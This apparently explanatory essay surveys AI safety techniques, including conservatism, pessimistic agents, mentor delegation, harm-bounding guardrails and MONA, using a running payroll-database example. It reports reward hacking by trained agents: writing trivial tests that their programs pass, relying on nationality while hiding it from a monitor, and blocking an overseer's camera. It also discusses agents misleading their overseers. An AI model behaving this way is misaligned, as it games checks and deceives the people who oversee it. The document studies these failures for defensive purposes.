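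For some tasks this is a small sacrifice. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent in a boat-racing game that scored points by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets. It scored only about 20% more than a boat that won the race, so a quantilizer could give up those extra points and choose from a wide range of winning strategies. The sacrifice is much larger when people hardly ever think of the best action. If one expert in a million would find it, an AI with 1/q = 10 will choose it at most once in 100,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues accept a similar limit on their proposal, and aim for decently superhuman performance rather than the best possible.

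In the payroll case, a quantilizer can achieve at most 64, compared with 80 for the migration and 70 for rebuilding the index every time. Lowering q to 0.1 raises the chance that Arthur chooses the migration to one half, but Arthur would choose the configuration change the other half of the time. No value of q keeps the migration and excludes the configuration change, because the configuration change has the higher visible value.

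## Conservatism: staying with what has been seen and approved

A quantilizer sometimes makes the configuration change because one administrator in twenty would. A conservative agent is more restricted and stays close to what people have already done without harm and approved. Suppose the company has restarted its database and rebuilt its indexes many times, but has never tried the other two options. Arthur may then only restart the database or rebuild the indexes.

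People often choose this way in everyday life. Most couldn't name the chemicals in a loaf of bread, but they have good reason to think it is safe to eat. A good record can even be evidence about effects that nobody considered. If the company's backups have worked after each of 500 index rebuilds, they will probably work after the next one, whether or not anyone was thinking about backups.

### Narrow categories

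Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, which presents an idea of Yudkowsky's, starts with a guessing game. Someone has a category of numbers in mind, and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it but 4, 14 and 28 don't. Several rules fit these answers, and they disagree about other numbers:

| Rule | Accepts 7? | Accepts 9? | Accepts 23? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | yes | yes | yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | yes | yes | no |
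| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | yes | no | no |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | no | no | no |

A system that learns the simplest rule will accept every odd number, including ones very unlike the examples. This is dangerous if the system searches for whatever fits the rule best. An AI trained on pictures of smiling people to produce smiles might fill the world with microscopic smiley faces. A conservative concept, like the rule about primes, accepts as little as possible while staying fairly simple. The last rule in the table is even narrower, but it only lists the examples, so it never allows anything new.

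Arbital's main illustration is an AI that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. Its designers could show it a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a bad example, but the AI might still use ricin. If they add ricin to the bad examples, it might use radioactive iodine. A conservative AI would stay close to the good burritos it has seen. None of them contained poison, so it would avoid all three without anyone listing them. Its concept of a good burrito has to describe the burritos themselves, not pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one.

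It is hard to say how narrow the concept should be. Taylor et al. (2016) imagine showing an AI detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers. If its concept of a screwdriver is too simple, it may make tiny ones because they are cheap to make. If the concept is too narrow, it can't make any, because no new screwdriver will exactly match a scan. They are not sure that the sensible middle ground is a natural category.

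One option is to accept only the clear cases. In "Knows What It Knows" learning, a system keeps every rule that still seems plausible and gives an answer only when all the rules agree. Otherwise it asks a person. With the first three rules in the table, it would accept 7 and ask about 9 and 23. If it also kept the fourth rule, it would ask about 7 too. Under certain conditions, such a system makes no serious mistakes and asks only a limited number of questions. But one of its rules has to be correct, and in 2016 efficient methods existed only for simple sets of rules.

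In a comment to Yudkowsky, Christiano (2016) argued that designers didn't need to build in conservative concepts. Suppose a judge can tell whether a burrito is good by examining it. An AI that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" can then earn a high reward by making definite burritos. Ordinary training should therefore lead it to do so, which leaves building the judge as the hard part.

Yudkowsky asked in reply whether this assumed a judge that nobody could fool with a poison unknown to its builders. Christiano agreed that finding a strategy for the judge was the biggest open problem in his approach. His argument makes conservatism unnecessary only if informed oversight works. Without such a judge, a narrow concept may still prevent some mistakes.

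### Ordinary bananas

In a work of fiction, Yudkowsky lists the principles that a more careful civilisation would follow if an emergency forced it to build a limited AI quickly. The AI's task should be limited in time, space and effort, and the AI should stop at an adequate solution instead of looking for the best one. It should treat no outcome as vastly better or worse than ordinary ones, and should work on subtasks whose effects are short-lived. Separate components should check its plans for danger. It should think in concepts its operators can follow, because Yudkowsky considers it dangerous to rely on explanations the AI composes for them. Operators should do the most important steps themselves where they can, and everything the AI builds should have an off switch. The AI should not model other minds in detail or learn about subjects its task doesn't require. The list also includes the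 low-impact principle, with its warning about the cancer patient.

Under the principle of conservatism, an AI should use an ordinary banana if one will solve the problem, rather than a banana genetically engineered for the purpose. This applies to plans as well as objects. Arbital's conservative planner would make a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them, even if it could build one with microscopic machines. Yudkowsky adds that the AI shouldn't look for the *least* surprising solution, because anything at an extreme may be strange in other ways.

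Another principle on the list is whitelisting, which means permitting only approved actions. This blocks any action nobody has examined, whereas a list of forbidden actions protects only against dangers somebody has thought of. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a strict version, the low-bandwidth Oracle. This AI can affect the world only by answering questions, and it must choose each answer from a list that people know or strongly suspect is safe. For example, it can choose the best of ten repair plans but can't propose a new one.

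The fictional civilisation doesn't expect any single principle to be enough, and would rather not build the AI at all. Arbital also presents conservatism as one component among several. For example, a planner could report its unusual steps to a person instead of avoiding them. Arthur could then propose the migration and wait for the staff to check it.

### Planning for the worst

A whitelist works for ten repair plans but not for an agent in a complicated world, because such an agent almost never meets exactly the same situation twice. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) define a "pessimistic" agent that becomes cautious about new things without a list.

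The agent considers many models of how the world might work, and gives each a probability that it updates as it observes more. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to more than a fraction β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case:

π = argmax over plans π′ of (min over kept models ν of V(π′, ν))

Here V(π′, ν) is the reward the agent expects from plan π′ if model ν is correct. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 90% chance that the configuration change is worth 90 and a 10% chance that it is worth 0, and he is sure that rebuilding the index is worth 70. The change has the higher expected value, at 81. With β = 0.85 he keeps only the first model and makes the change. With β = 0.95 he keeps both, so the change's worst case is 0 and he rebuilds the index instead.

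Such an agent would rarely try anything, so it also has a mentor, who might be a human. At each step it draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It hands control to the mentor if that estimate exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if it values every plan at zero.

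Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w)

where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true model of the world. The constant c depends on E, and is larger when E is easier to describe. The designers don't have to know what E is.

The proof uses an alternative model that matches the real world until E happens and gives zero reward afterwards. Until E happens, both this model and the true one fit the agent's observations equally well, so the alternative's probability stays at c times that of the true model. If β is close enough to 1, the agent never stops considering the alternative. Any action that causes E then has a worst case of zero reward afterwards, so the agent either does something else or hands over to the mentor. Cohen later used a similar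 construction to show how a model of human behaviour can fail after a new event, whereas the pessimistic agent is safer because it can't rule out the alternative.

The required caution can be extreme. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act first for a while helps, because the agent then starts with a better idea of the truth. If this raised w to 50%, β could be as low as 0.999995.

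With probability 1, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. It can also outperform the mentor. If heads earns 1 and tails earns ½, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter suspect, on informal grounds, that a 99% pessimistic agent could outperform people in complicated settings too, because people very often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain.

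The twin-world argument doesn't depend on E being bad, so the agent is also discouraged from causing harmless and useful events that have never happened. Cohen and Hutter's agent is also impractical to compute unless its set of models is very simple, and they give no limit on how long it takes to match the mentor. The guarantee also doesn't cover what the mentor does. If the mentor is an administrator who makes the configuration change one time in twenty, the change has a 51% chance of happening by the fourteenth time Arthur hands over this decision.

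### Delegating where there may be a trap

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proposed a related agent for worlds with traps, which are states that permanently reduce the reward an agent can earn. In the paper's simplest example, one action earns 1 every time and the other leads to a state that earns 0 forever. An agent that doesn't know which is which can only find out by trying one, and it can't undo a wrong choice. Most theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent regularly starts again.

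Kosoy's agent can delegate any action to an advisor. It begins with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves, and drops those that become too improbable. It picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis still on the list rules out the advisor taking that action. If one does, the agent delegates.

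This works if the advisor never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent then comes close to the best possible performance, even if the advisor is mediocre. If the agent plans over a period 16 times as long, Kosoy's upper limit on delegations roughly doubles, and the limit on lost reward per step roughly halves.

That result is good, but its proof requires finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. It also requires an advisor that is always safe, so Arthur would take the administrators' occasional use of the configuration change as evidence that the change isn't a trap.

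### How often the agent has to ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study agents that can meet endless new situations. They measure success by the probability of getting through every step without a catastrophe. They prove that, in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action. Learning the answer in one section doesn't help in the others, so an agent that asks too seldom has to guess in most of them.

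The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn and if local generalization holds. Local generalization means that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the difference in risk at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The agent can then act on what it has learned when the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar situation, and ask otherwise. Over time, both how often it asks and its extra risk compared with the mentor fall towards zero.

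Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that also have to earn a high reward. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the limit on questions over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constant factors, this comes to the following share of steps:

| Numbers describing a situation | Over a million steps | Over a billion steps |
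|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

These figures come from an upper limit, and a real agent might need to ask much less often. But they show that a guarantee of being "eventually self-sufficient" is weak when a situation has many features, as the state of a company's computer system does. A mentor who had to answer even 39% of a billion questions would be doing a large part of the work.

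### Bounding the probability of harm

The agents above are designed to plan cautiously. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, instead suggest a separate guardrail that estimates how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

They compare the problem to consulting a committee. Its members hold different theories, all of which fit the evidence, and one theory is correct but nobody knows which. A majority vote goes wrong if the correct member is in the minority. Using the most alarming forecast is safe, because the true risk can't be higher than that. But some theories are much less plausible than others, so the guardrail ranks them by probability. It keeps a theory if that theory has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. The bound is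 then

P(harm) ≤ max over kept theories τ of P(harm | τ)

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at every step, provided α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability. If that initial probability is 1% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0005.

Precedent affects the guardrail's decisions by changing these probabilities. A theory in which rebuilding an index destroys backups loses nearly all its probability after 500 rebuilds that left the backups working. A similar theory about the configuration change keeps its probability because the company has never tried the change, so the guardrail blocks it.

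Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated agent that had to learn which of ten levers gave the highest rewards. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the round ended, so the most rewarding levers were also the most dangerous. The tests covered 10,000 rounds of up to 25 pulls each. With α close to 0, the guardrail prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, and the agent got little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging the theories' forecasts, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

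That result is disappointing because the method's advantage was supposed to be that it does not average. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among their open problems, along with the difficulty of computing the probabilities and the danger that an agent will learn to exploit errors in the estimates.

Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI. Two methods from 2026, Overman and Bayati's adjustable penalty and the one in *Conformal Policy Control*, set their level of caution using measured harm instead of searching for the most alarming plausible theory. They are easier to run, but they miss harm that nobody measures.

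### Precedented in what respect?

All these methods need some way to tell whether a new case is like the old ones, and every action is new in some respect. Even restarting the payroll database is unprecedented in a sense, because the database has never been exactly this size before. But the company has probably changed configuration settings thousands of times, so Arthur's configuration change has a long record of success if the relevant description is "changing a setting".

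The right description would mention whether a setting affects the records that the backups need, but an administrator who knew to include that feature would already understand the danger. This is Christiano's objection again, that deciding which similarities matter requires knowing something about the effects.

Plaut and colleagues use a medical example to discuss the same problem in the 2025 paper. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, an agent that compares only sizes will wrongly treat them as alike. A better description would treat the two spots as very different. Plaut and colleagues reply that the agent doesn't need this description. It only needs to detect when a situation is unfamiliar, which they consider difficult but more manageable.

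I think this reply is partly right, in that people often notice something is odd before they know what is wrong with it.

An administrator might hesitate to change a setting that colleagues never touch, even without knowing that it affects the backups. So recognising an unfamiliar action requires less knowledge than foreseeing its effects, but it still requires some sense of which differences tend to matter.

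An agent could also compare cases under many descriptions and go ahead only if the action is familiar under all of them. This is safer, but with enough descriptions every new action is unfamiliar under at least one, as when the list of four numbers made the learner ask about 7.

Some actions are unprecedented under almost any sensible description. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an AI that did so would be a very poor imitation of one. Their argument is about AIs trained to imitate people, but it suggests that conservatism is more reliable against extreme actions than against ordinary errors such as a bad database setting.

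Stuart Armstrong has explored a different approach, concept extrapolation, which aims to extend an AI's concepts sensibly to new situations, such as an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread (AXRP podcast, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, 2022). This could allow the AI to do more new work than narrowing its concepts would, but the AI then has to extend them as people intended.

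The choice of description matters more when the search is powerful. Arbital warns that even a narrow concept may include a few dangerous cases, and that an AI searching it for the best option may find them. One suggested remedy is to treat an option as unusual if it is the only permitted one with the property the AI is looking for. But any option the AI chooses is special in at least one way, because the AI chose it.

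### Harm that nobody noticed

Even if everyone agrees on what counts as the same action, its record may make it look safer than it is. The diseases asbestos causes take many years to appear, so builders used it for decades before most people knew how dangerous it was, and each year of use added to its apparent record of safety.

The formal methods can fail in the same way. Suppose the mentor makes the configuration change while Arthur is watching. Payroll speeds up and nothing seems to go wrong. Arthur's observations now contradict the twin world in which all rewards stop after the change, so he rules it out and his pessimism no longer holds him back. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem with their guardrail. A theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts *recorded* harm fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. If harm goes unrecorded, the evidence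 starts to favour the second theory, which is the wrong one.

A sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both theories until the records first fail, so it can block an agent's first attempt to interfere with the records. This partly addresses deliberate tampering, but it doesn't help with backups that nobody has tested.

A company can make its precedents more trustworthy by waiting longer before it counts an action as harmless, and by checking more things in the meantime. If it tries to restore its data from the backups every month, a change made two months ago with no reported problems has passed a relevant test. Experience from many companies is even better, since one of them may have run a check that the others didn't think of. These practices help by uncovering effects, but an effect that no one checks for can stay hidden however many times the action is repeated.

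### What conservatism costs

If the company has done only the restart and the index rebuild before, the best permitted action is the index rebuild, worth 70. This is better than the quantilizer's 64 and 80 points better than the configuration change, but 10 points less than the migration would have earned.

Arthur could recover those points by asking the staff. They can follow the migration line by line, so they could approve it and get the full 80. But if he also asks about the configuration change, they have to judge an unfamiliar action whose only visible effect is a faster payroll. With conservatism, the staff know which actions need a closer look, but they still have to decide what to do about each one.

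Learning from a mentor's choices is riskier. Administrators choose the migration twice as often as the configuration change, so Arthur has a two-in-three chance of seeing the migration first. If he keeps watching, he will eventually see both. Both will then have a precedent, and he will prefer the configuration change because its visible value is higher.

Conservatism makes an AI only slightly less useful for routine work such as processing invoices or restarting servers, where most cases resemble earlier ones. It limits the AI much more when the value of the work lies in doing something for the first time. Arbital's conservative planner, if told to make people smile, might give them existing drugs but would not invent new ones. The same restriction would make it almost useless for discovering medicines unless somebody approved each new compound, and that person would have no record of safe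 use to rely on.

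## Myopic approval: rewarding each step by the overseer's forecast

Conservatism keeps Arthur, the AI in the payroll case, away from the migration because the company has never done one. Yet the staff can follow the plan line by line and tell beforehand that it will help. In January 2025, Google DeepMind published a training method that relies on this sort of judgement. The overseer forecasts how useful each step will be, and the agent's reward depends on the forecast instead of on what happens later.

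Farquhar and colleagues' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), turns Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents into a testable training procedure. In a post about the work, they compare the strategies people know how to evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Other oversight researchers try to enlarge the lit area, whereas MONA is meant to remove the agent's incentive to leave it. The overseer doesn't have to recognise a bad strategy when the agent tries one, which would avoid much of the difficulty with the rule.

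### Rewards now and rewards later

Consider an agent that takes a series of steps. At step t it is in situation sₜ, takes action aₜ and receives a reward r. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the agent to maximise

r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …]

where E is the average over everything that might happen next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Because of the later terms, training reinforces an action that earns little in itself but sets up a large reward further on. Game-playing AIs learn deep strategies this way, and agents can learn to tamper with their own evaluation in the same way.

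MONA drops all the later terms and adds a forecast:

r_now(sₜ, aₜ) + r_foresight(sₜ, aₜ)

The first part is the reward for the immediate result. The second is foresight approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how the rest of the task goes.

Suppose Arthur has to write a speed test for the payroll database and then tune the database. His first reward is the overseer's rating of the test, and his second is his own score on it. The overseer gives 8 points for a thorough test and 7 for an easy one, without noticing how little the easy one covers. After tuning, Arthur can score 60 on the thorough test or 95 on the easy one. Ordinary training with γ = 1 adds the two rewards, which gives 8 + 60 = 68 for the thorough test and 7 + 95 = 102 for the easy one, so Arthur learns to write easy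 tests. MONA judges the test-writing step by the overseer's rating alone, 8 against 7, so he learns to write thorough tests and then to do as well on them as he can. The overseer only has to rate the thorough test slightly higher, and doesn't have to realise that the easy one is a trick.

Farquhar and colleagues call the easy test a multi-step reward hack, one that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. A single-step hack earns a high reward with one bad action. MONA is meant to prevent only multi-step hacks. They consider this worthwhile because a single action gives an agent fewer ways to undermine its evaluation, does less damage, and is less likely to take the agent into situations no human has experienced.

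### What the agent gains by controlling

The paper's main theorem makes the argument about incentives precise using a causal influence diagram. The diagram shows an agent's decision, the later states of the world and the rewards, with arrows from each to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to a reward used to judge that decision.

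In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to the end of the task. Every state produces a reward that counts toward the agent's total, so the agent has an incentive to control all the later states and rewards.

A MONA agent's action affects the same later states, but the rewards in those states don't count towards its decision. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent's incentives extend only to the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. When Arthur writes his speed test, he affects his later score but gains nothing from making that score easy to raise.

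The proof takes only a few lines because the diagram already contains most of the argument. The diagram has no arrow from later states to the approval, so the theorem applies only if the overseer rates each action without seeing what it leads to. Even then, the agent has an incentive to control the approval itself, and it can gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

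### Three experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both kinds of agent received the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether later rewards also reinforced earlier steps. The comparison therefore also tested a common suggestion for preventing hacking, which is to reward good individual steps as well as good results, and found that this wasn't enough in these experiments.

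In **test-driven coding**, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash read a short programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not how much of the problem the tests covered. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Each problem also had ten to twenty good tests that were kept out of training, so the researchers could measure how well the programs really worked. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it otherwise solved these problems too well to have anything to learn.

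Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents scored higher than the MONA agents on the tests they wrote themselves and lower on the hidden ones. One task was to write a program that sorts a list of numbers. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, with a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Both kinds of agent had tried writing easy tests during training, but only the ordinary agents learned to rely on them.

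In the **loan decisions** experiment, the same model read invented loan applications. The researchers designed the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and their nationality predicted it 100%. The agent first summarised the application, and a monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The agent then accepted or rejected the application based only on the summary, earning 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. An agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

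The ordinary agents scored almost perfectly while hardly ever triggering the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, these agents did much worse, so their decisions must have depended on nationality. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to them. The researchers ran each method five times.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still used nationality without mentioning it. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. If so, removing the monitor's score from the reward isn't enough to keep an agent's reasoning transparent.

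The **camera gridworld** allowed longer plans. On a small grid, an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the round when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box, then push both into the hole. The researchers calculated the overseer's forecasts for an agent that did the task as intended, and added random errors to some of them.

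They then varied the planning horizon, the number of steps whose real rewards counted. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent didn't learn to block the camera. Hacking became more common as the horizon grew. When the forecasts were poor, a one-step agent often failed at the task, but an agent with a somewhat longer horizon could do it without hacking. So a designer with an unreliable overseer can compensate for poor forecasts by counting real rewards over more steps, at some risk that the agent will learn to hack again.

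In a version where the agent needed several boxes to block the camera, longer horizons stayed safe. This helps only a designer who knows how many steps the hack takes, and that designer could probably prevent the hack directly. In another variation, the agent started out always blocking the camera. Training with MONA stopped this about as quickly as it taught the task from scratch, so the method can remove a habit as well as prevent one.

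These are good results, but the researchers chose tasks in which hacking was easy to produce and measure. The two language-model tasks were only two steps long, and the forecasts in the grid task came from an agent that already behaved correctly. An experiment with two bidders in a series of auctions was inconclusive. The researchers expected the bidders to learn to collude under ordinary training but not under MONA. Under ordinary training, the bidders tried several ways of colluding but didn't settle on any.

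### Forecasts and trial runs

An overseer who wants better forecasts might run a simulation to see what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan experiment. They gave each summary to a separate, unchanging copy of the model, which decided on the loan. They then used the reward for that decision as the approval, in place of a model's rating of the summary. The agent in training still learned only from its immediate reward.

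The hacking came back. The agent learned to write summaries that did not openly mention nationality but led the other model to decide by it. The diagram now had an arrow from the later decision to the approval, so the agent had an incentive to influence that decision. Hidden references to nationality were very effective at doing so, and the approval now measured whether a summary worked rather than whether it looked good to the overseer.

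Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to compute the approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer rates an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Forecast the result if the overseer finished the task | Rejects good actions that the overseer couldn't follow up |
| Forecast the result if the agent finished the task | The agent may persuade the overseer that a bad action is good |
| Ask a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high score without revealing that a hack produces it |
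| Finish the task in a simulation and use the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Let the AI finish in a simulation | Training reinforces any hack that works in the simulation |
| Let the AI finish in the real world | This is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

They expect the second to usually be the right choice, because people can often judge a plan that they couldn't have devised or carried out. The third is appealing for difficult tasks but gives up some of the benefit. Traders in a prediction market profit from predicting the reward correctly. If they noticed that a loan summary contained hidden information about nationality, they would bet on a high score, and the overseer would approve of the summary without knowing why.

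In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action. Suppose an agent has to book a table, and an inattentive overseer approves a click on the restaurant's menu instead of the booking page. If the overseer can see that the menu has opened, they can approve of going back. But they must not use the results of the agent's later actions.

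The distinction is harder to maintain over a long period of training because the overseer also learns from results. The overseer still makes each forecast before the action, but gradually comes to reward whatever seemed to work the last few times, including actions whose harm nobody noticed. Past results then influence training through the overseer's memory, as they did in the trial run, but more slowly.

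### Approval that has to be learned

The overseer in the camera experiment made perfect forecasts. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) examined what happens when the overseer is instead a trained model that makes mistakes. Heath first confirmed the original difference between the agents using the MONA researchers' released data. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and hacked its reward 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent with perfect forecasts never hacked its reward and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

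Heath then replaced the perfect forecasts with two simple models trained on examples of the agent's behaviour. One predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted how likely it was to lead to hacking. Approval was the first prediction minus the second. In the best run, the agent again never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

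This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack. Heath makes this point too. He adds that he trained each agent for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting once. With more training, the agent might have learned the task or learned to hack. His overseer also needed examples of hacking to learn from, whereas MONA's main attraction is that nobody has to know what a hack looks like.

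Today's agents take hundreds of steps in a single task, so experiments with two steps leave much of the question open, and experiments on larger agents would be more useful. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes several ways to limit how hard an AI optimizes. It reports that these methods are untested in frontier systems, with the notable exception of myopic training with approval feedback, but the tests it cites are those by Farquhar and colleagues. One of those researchers explained in the discussion that they had tried more realistic settings but had found it very hard to get multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models at all. He expected this to have become easier, and said that the core team had moved on to other work.

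### How large a step should be

MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the coding experiment, some agents wrote programs that looked up each of their ten test cases and returned the expected answer, without solving the problem. The penalty for long programs eventually removed the incentive to do this, but someone had to think of adding that penalty.

The designer chooses what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided it is well below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable harm. A step might be one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. It could also be as small as a mouse click, but an overseer can hardly judge the value of a single click, and rating each one takes time. One of the researchers suggested grouping perhaps a hundred clicks into a step for an agent that uses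 a computer.

On a company's servers, an agent's short action can have large effects. Arthur can use one command to write a script and schedule it to run every night for a year. This counts as a single step under MONA, so an overseer who approves it has approved everything the script will do. Armstrong's robot similarly escaped a low-impact penalty by building a helper. Each step therefore has to be limited in its possible effects, and the overseer needs some idea of those effects to judge whether it is.

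Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that for a strongly superhuman AI, the longest safe step may be very short, and nobody knows how short. A sufficiently capable AI might cause a catastrophe with a single email. For an AI that capable, any step short enough for the overseer to judge would be too short to be useful.

### Misleading the forecaster

A MONA agent still tries to earn the highest forecast it can, and forecasts contain errors. Suppose Arthur can choose from 1,000 plans, each with a true value of 50. The overseer's forecasts are right on average, but have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest forecast will be about 82. If the payroll migration is also on the list with a correct forecast of 80, Arthur will probably choose an overrated plan and lose the company 30 points, even though nobody has deceived anybody. The more options the agent can search through, the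 more random error will inflate the highest forecast.

The damage is greater when the agent can cause the overseer's errors, for instance by describing a plan in flattering terms. A reader of the post asked whether a computer-using agent would learn to produce actions that look good to its judges but accomplish nothing. One of the researchers replied that he didn't expect this from a weak agent, since an overseer who mistakenly approves one click can correct the mistake at the next. Another participant argued that a rater is surely easier to fool about the result of a week's work than about one step in it. Both answers are reasonable for agents that people can still follow, but less reassuring for an agent that is much better at persuading than its overseer is at judging.

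Farquhar and colleagues present MONA as a partial solution and recommend combining it with methods that strengthen the overseer. MONA would then deal with hacks spread over many steps, and the stronger overseer would deal with the rest. Christiano's informed oversight would be one way to strengthen the overseer, if anybody could build it. The overseer would have an easier job than under informed oversight alone, because they would only have to judge steps whose size the designer has chosen.

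### An agent that plans ahead anyway

The theorem concerns what training rewards, but a trained agent might behave in ways that training never specifically rewarded. Language models learn by predicting one word at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Similarly, an agent trained one step at a time can plan many steps ahead.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticised myopic training in 2020, showed that this is more than a remote possibility. Take any approval function M, which rates each action a in each state s. There is always an ordinary reward under which the best long-term strategy is to take the action that M rates highest:

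R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the state that follows. The subtraction takes away whatever the agent could gain from the next state, so nothing is left to gain by looking further ahead. A myopic agent and a far-sighted one can therefore earn the best possible score in their own training by behaving identically. If working out a long plan is a good way to find actions that the overseer rates highly, myopic training will favour agents that do so.

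Farquhar and colleagues accept that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted thinking. They also describe a worse case, in which an agent with goals of its own chooses an action now that commits its later self to pursuing them. The reward doesn't encourage this, but training might happen to produce such an agent anyway. The path to a terrible multi-step hack might also be the one that looks best to people at every step.

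The choice of training method still matters despite Ngo's result, because the equivalent reward comes from the overseer's forecasts. An ordinary reward based on how fast payroll ran afterwards is very different, and the loan experiment showed how much that difference can matter. So the protection comes mostly from the source of the rewards. Training on one step at a time prevents rewards for later results from influencing earlier decisions.

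Ngo's other main objection concerns the forecasts. If an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, the supervisor has to predict where the story is going to rate the first paragraph. If the story will contain clever propaganda in favour of AI, a very good forecast will include the propaganda and may persuade the supervisor. A vaguer forecast would avoid this, but he doubted it would be good enough for difficult work. Someone rating the construction of a rocket step by step, for example, has to know months ahead which bolts it will need.

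This is a serious problem for an overseer who must work out the agent's plan alone. It is less serious if the agent has written the plan down, just as an engineer with a rocket's drawings can check the size of a bolt without having to infer the rest of the rocket from it. The staff in the payroll case can rate each part of the migration because they have the full plan, but they depend on the plan being complete and on the agent following it.

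### What the forecast includes

MONA doesn't test whether the overseer understands an action's effects, because the overseer only gives each action a numerical forecast and never has to list the effects behind it. But an effect the overseer hasn't thought of can't raise that forecast. Apart from the immediate reward, the agent's training therefore depends only on what the overseer understands about each action and what the overseer gets wrong about it. MONA relies on the overseer's own foresight, whereas low-impact measures, quantilization and conservatism use the size of effects, the frequency of actions or precedent as substitutes for understanding.

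The remaining effects still happen. If the migration will damage the company's tax records in a way that nobody expects, MONA does not prevent or reduce the damage. It makes the agent less likely to choose an action *because of* an effect that nobody foresaw. Ordinary training reinforces an action that happens to disable an attack detector, since fewer reported attacks mean higher rewards later. Under MONA, the drop in later reports does not affect the reward for that action, so the agent will disable the detector only by accident or for some other reason.

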